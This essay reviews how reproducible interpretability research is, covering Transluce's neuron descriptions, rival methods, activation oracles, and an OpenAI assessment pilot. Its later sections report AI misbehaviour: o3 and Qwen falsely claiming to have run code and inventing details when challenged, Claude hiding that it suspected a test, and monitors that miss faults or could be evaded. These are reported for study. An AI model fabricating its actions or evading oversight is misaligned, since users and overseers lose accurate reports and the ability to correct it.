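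- A comparison with other models used ten runs per model but gives error rates such as 95% and 85%, which ten runs cannot produce.

The effect of the layout is plausible, and anyone with the weights can easily check it by typing in both versions of the question. The claim about even-numbered heads needs replication by another group before anyone relies on it.

### Testing the descriptions against a rival

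*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), from Tel Aviv University, is the most direct outside check of the 2024 descriptions. It introduces ROTATE, a method that starts from a neuron's weights instead of the texts that activate it. These weights form a direction in the model's internal space, and each direction favours some words in the vocabulary over others. ROTATE searches for nearby directions that strongly favour a few words and hardly affect the rest, on the theory that each represents a single concept. After finding one, it sets those words aside and searches again. A language model then describes each direction, with the help of some example texts, and combines these descriptions into one for the whole neuron.

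Avrahamy and colleagues compared these descriptions with Transluce's for 150 random neurons from three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An AI judge saw a text that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. They asked the judge twice, swapping the order of the descriptions, and counted a tie if its choice changed.

ROTATE won in nearly every setting. Its largest margins were on texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, where it won 63% to 69% of the comparisons. Choi and colleagues had warned that their descriptions, written from the most extreme examples, might miss what a neuron does at lower activations. The Tel Aviv result suggests they were right, and the problem begins only slightly below the top-ranked texts.

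The size of ROTATE's advantage is less certain. All of the test texts activated the neuron, so a description that listed many concepts had more chances to fit and wasn't penalised for the wrong ones. Transluce's simulation score, which includes random texts, does penalise such a description. The moderately activating texts also came from the Pile, which supplied ROTATE's own examples. But ROTATE also won on texts from Transluce's held-out FineWeb set, so the shared source can't fully explain its advantage. Scoring both sets of descriptions with Transluce's simulator, whose weights are public, would help determine how large the advantage is.

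### Are neurons the right thing to describe?

All of this work assumes that individual neurons are worth interpreting. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested that assumption in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) by comparing neurons with transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate one of a model's MLP blocks using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers train transcoders because they expect these features to be easier to interpret than neurons.

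In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many features were near-copies of single neurons. In the later layers, these copies made up roughly half of all active features. They were also the most dependable features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, most features that appeared both times were copies of neurons.

In one example, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Transluce had studied. Another group had traced addition in this model to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features corresponding to these neurons in three public transcoders, and removing the features' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The two groups were able to find the same neurons by different methods because both could download the same weights.

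They also found weaknesses in neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably harder across the whole range of activations, which fits the result from Tel Aviv. Neurons also represented specific two-word phrases poorly. The best transcoder feature for a phrase responded most strongly to that phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. When they built circuits with RelP, Google's transcoders for Gemma captured more of the model's computation than neurons did, although another common type of transcoder did not. Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons match SAEs therefore doesn't extend to every alternative.

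The interpretability company Goodfire reached a more favourable conclusion a month later, using a newer and larger model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which routes each token through a small selection of its MLP blocks. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks on each run, the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others, though some did have several.

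AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on the neurons, rather than only reading exemplars. Given a description, a judge model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a random text is unlikely to resemble the description. A harder test replaced a neuron with predictions based on its description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

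This extends the general approach to another company's model, but it does not confirm Transluce's descriptions of Llama and may add to the doubts about them. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. Monitor shows only the top and bottom hundred-thousandth, a band 3,000 times narrower. If Llama's neurons behave like Qwen's, much of their influence lies outside the range Transluce described.

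## Where do open weights stop making findings reproducible?

The Tel Aviv group could test Transluce's descriptions because it had the same Llama weights. But Llama was only one of the models that produced those descriptions, and Transluce has since studied models that are much larger or closed.

### Closed models inside the tools

Transluce generated the published descriptions with a version of GPT-4o-mini it had fine-tuned. OpenAI hosts such models and restricts them to the customer who made them, so outsiders have never been able to use this one, and it is unclear whether Transluce still can. Monitor also uses two standard OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and text-embedding-3-large, to group neurons by meaning. Anyone with an account can use these while OpenAI offers them. Monitor's code is public, so a user could replace them with open models, but the groups would change.

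Dasdan and colleagues used the hosted copy of Monitor to collect data for a paper dated October 2026, although the service often failed. They recorded which version of Transluce's published code they had read, but they could not look inside the service and had to assume it was running that code. Monitor's future is also uncertain, since the menu on Transluce's *Research* page now lists only one product, Docent, which analyses transcripts of AI agents.

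In September 2024, Goodfire opened a similar tool, a chat interface for steering Llama-3-8B with an SAE, which it described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. By February 2026, it had deprecated both the interface and the API. Researchers could still use the two SAEs that Goodfire had put on Hugging Face in January 2025 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). But the example notebooks used Goodfire's API, and the release didn't cover the older Llama-3-8B model used in the demo. Someone who had found an interesting feature in that demo would have to look for it again in a different model.

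Transluce's users are better protected because its downloadable Llama explainer scored at least as well as the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. The Llama explainer's descriptions would be worded differently from the published ones, so using it wouldn't reproduce them exactly, but it would give readers the check they need to decide whether a description is right.

A closed model is a bigger problem when it scores descriptions than when it proposes them. If GPT-4o-mini proposes a bad description, the open simulator should give it a low score. But if a closed model does the scoring, nobody can repeat the measurement once the company withdraws the model. A change of judge model may explain why Transluce's two studies reported such different rates of harmful advice about pills.

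Transluce still mixes open and closed models. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) describes a plan to train a model that answers questions about other models. One of his example programs tests whether a model does worse work when told it is being evaluated. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the tasks and the open-weight Qwen3-32B grades the replies, which is safer for reproducibility than the reverse. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a paper with code on Transluce's GitHub, depends more on a closed model. Its subject, Qwen3.6-27B, is open-weight, but Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the questions and answers for the first stage of training. Publishing those questions and answers would remove most of the dependence.

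### What Llama's weights leave out

The Llama 3.1 licence allows researchers to study, modify and share the model. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta, and anyone who distributes a model built on Llama must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Neither condition would stop a university group from repeating a neuron experiment.

A more serious limit is that nobody outside Meta has Llama's training data. If Bible verses contribute to the 9.11 mistake, as Transluce suggested, the association presumably came from that data. With access to it, a researcher could count the passages in which numbers like 9.11 are verses or dates, remove them, train a small model on the rest and see whether the mistake became less common.

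The same gap affects the investigator agents' results on TruthfulQA. Llama's replies can't show whether it picked up the misconceptions from ordinary web pages or saw the test itself during training.

Researchers can inspect the training data of OLMo, Ai2's fully open family of models. Ai2 also publishes copies of the models saved at intervals during training, and its OLMoTrace tool searches the training text for word-for-word matches with a model's reply. A researcher who found an "East Coast beer" neuron in OLMo could find out when it appeared and which documents the model had trained on just before. To test whether those documents caused the neuron to form, the researcher would have to retrain a model without them.

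OLMo's open data also helps people who study other models. The introspective oversight researchers studied Qwen using prompts from Dolci, a collection of instruction data released with OLMo.

Open weights are enough to reproduce most of Transluce's 2024 claims, because those claims are about what Llama's neurons do. Running the same pipeline on OLMo, whose training data is also public, would let researchers study how the data shaped the neurons as well. They would first have to write code to train a simulator for OLMo's tokenizer.

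### From eight billion weights to a trillion

Llama-3.1-8B, the model Transluce described, was small even in 2024, and Meta has since become more cautious about releasing its models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Chinese companies now make the strongest open-weight models. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 brought open models closer to the state of the art in 2026 than they had been since Llama 3. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* puts its nearest open rival, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, well behind. Kimi K3 has around three trillion weights, nearly 400 times as many as Llama-3.1-8B.

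Outsiders can therefore download a model close to the frontier, but few can run it at a useful speed. Willison (2026) reports that a hobbyist ran an earlier Kimi model on a laptop with 128 GB of memory at about 1.7 tokens per second. That is fast enough to try a few prompts but far too slow for collecting exemplars, for which Choi and colleagues processed billions of tokens.

Transluce has moved on to larger models, publishing *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models* in August 2026. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes an activation oracle as a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. For example, a user can ask what a model is hiding without first describing each of its neurons.

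Avoiding that step saves a great deal of money. If the number of neurons grew in proportion to the weights, a trillion-parameter model would have about 125 times as many as Llama-3.1-8B. At the 2024 price, describing them would cost

$$125 \times \$21{,}125 \approx \$2.6\ \text{million}.$$

The true figure would probably be somewhat lower, since each neuron in a larger model tends to have more weights.

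Reading the activations is much cheaper. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording them from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, to train an SAE. Recording one layer's activations on three billion tokens took ten machines with eight GPUs each about six hours. At the hourly price Transluce paid in 2024, those 480 GPU-hours would cost about $860, although GPUs large enough for this model probably cost more. The recorded activations filled 33 terabytes. Goodfire's engineers also had to modify the software that ran the model, because its speed optimisations split up and recombine the texts it processes. A small group could probably afford the computing time but might not have anyone able to do the engineering.

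Shared services can help. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), for example, used NDIF, a research service that hosts large open models, to read activations from Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers requested one layer at a time, retried failed calls, and discarded any conversation in which more than half the values were missing. A study that uses NDIF depends on a hosted service again, but less than one that uses Goodfire's demo, because another group could download the same weights and host them if NDIF closed.

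The oracles also need more checking than one might expect from their scale. In the introspective oversight paper, an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was worse at detecting misbehaviour than an outside model that only read the transcripts. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises another problem, found by Fornasiere and colleagues. They trained an oracle from each of several OLMo-2 models fixated on either Italian food or military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it shared with its base model but detect the other. Developers usually build an oracle from the model it will examine, so it could be weakest at detecting faults that the model already had.

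Fornasiere and colleagues could find this blind spot because they knew which fixation each model had. That kind of experiment requires a model that researchers can retrain, but the model doesn't need a trillion parameters. Smaller open models remain useful for finding out when a method fails, and Tigges and colleagues' work on Qwen gives some reason to expect that neuron methods will work beyond Llama. A claim about a particular trillion-parameter model still has to be tested on that model.

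### Findings about closed models

On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*. Transluce's researchers had access to an early version that had no tools for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, and when challenged it made up more details to defend the claim. In one conversation it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

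Readers can examine the conversations that Transluce published and could put the same questions to the public o3. This would show whether the released model had the same fault, but it would not repeat the original test, because the version Transluce tested was never public. The cause is harder to investigate. Transluce suggested, among other possibilities, that o3 had no access to its reasoning from earlier turns and so had no record of what it had actually done. Only OpenAI could test this properly, because it controlled whether o3 received that reasoning.

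Researchers can study the same fault in open models. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* gives an example in which Qwen3.6-27B falsely claims to have executed code and repeats the claim when the user asks about it. The researchers trained the model to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, called the observer, which they rewarded only for accuracy. The observer shares the assistant's weights and activations, so it may have information that isn't in the transcript. In this example, the observer correctly reports that no code ran.

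They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen bad transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Across five kinds of test, which included sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks, the results were:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer that shares the assistant's weights | 0.907 |
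| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Two outside models given the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The paper treats the low scores in the last row as evidence that sharing weights helps, but those two models also did worse than the outside model that had no such training, so they may simply have learned the task badly. On the conversations that most resembled the o3 case, in which the assistant claimed to have run code or to be human, the observer was only about as good as the best alternative. Still, if the average advantage holds up, it is a problem for outside evaluators, because only a closed model's developer could train an observer for it or allow someone else to.

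Outsiders can sometimes use a developer's published method but not check the finding published with it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic in which one model turns an activation into a written description and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The two are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to find cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. It corroborated these cases with other methods, and it released code and trained autoencoders for popular open models. Outsiders can therefore measure how often the method misleads on those models, but they have to rely on Anthropic's account of what it found in Claude.

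The second stage of the founders' plan was to take public methods into the leading labs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November 2026, describes a first attempt. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff are to work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents arguing that a model is safe. They may use some of their own tools, but the announced terms don't mention access to weights or activations, which the neuron tools would need.

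OpenAI has considerable control over the work:

- It approves the staff, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- It decides whether to grant any further access that they request.
- It sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models.

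The last condition matters most for reproducibility. Readers won't learn what Transluce found about the models the public is least able to examine.

The agreement gives Transluce some ways to show where its evidence is incomplete. Transluce has editorial control, subject to the two restrictions on publication, and will report which access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can also say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays Transluce nothing. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody besides the company's managers will see them, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's own oversight. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs.

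| | Llama neuron descriptions | Pre-release o3 | OpenAI pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Transluce can study | Weights and activations | Conversations | Models' replies and raw reasoning, past transcripts, internal tests and documents |
| What a reader can rerun | The same kind of description and scoring, with the open explainer and simulator | Nothing on the same version | Probably very little without OpenAI's help |
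| What a reader can check | Any neuron, by other methods | Whether a public version has the same fault | Published claims about how released models behave |

Transluce will see far more of OpenAI's work in the pilot than it saw of o3, but readers will have to rely more on Transluce's judgement. Its founders had wanted outsiders to be able to test an evaluator's work. In the pilot, outsiders can mostly check only whether Transluce's account of the conditions is plausible, unless OpenAI lets a second group examine the same material.

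### Misuse and gaming

Full publication can also help people who want to cause harm. Goodfire had worked with the security company Haize Labs to explore how steering particular features could get around a model's safeguards. Before releasing its Llama demo in 2024, Goodfire filtered out many harmful features and invited safety researchers to request access to them. The filter made casual misuse harder, but anyone with Llama's weights and enough computing power could train an unfiltered SAE.

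Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, sets rules for what the lab will publish. If a serious security flaw has a feasible fix, Transluce will generally tell the developer first and the public within 60 days. For faults such as sycophancy or deception, it decides case by case, partly because many have no known fix and publicity may help people choose a safer product. It may withhold details that would mainly help malicious users, especially for open-weight models. A company can repair a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Those lasting copies let other researchers rerun an experiment, but they are also a reason to withhold instructions for reproducing the most dangerous findings.

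Under the policy, Transluce may also keep back some of the prompts that broke a model's safeguards and use them to test whether a repair works more generally. If it published every prompt, the developer could train the model to refuse those prompts and leave the underlying weakness in place. An outsider can't rerun the test with the unpublished prompts, but can check the finding by writing new prompts of the same kind if Transluce has described the weakness clearly enough.

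Secret prompts offer less protection against a developer who trains a model to look harmless to a public tool. The introspective oversight experiment is slightly reassuring, because every other monitoring method worked better on average on the assistant after training than before. But the researchers rewarded accurate answers about the assistant and did not reward it for escaping detection. An experiment that did would better test how well a published tool works against such a developer, and open weights would let anyone run it.
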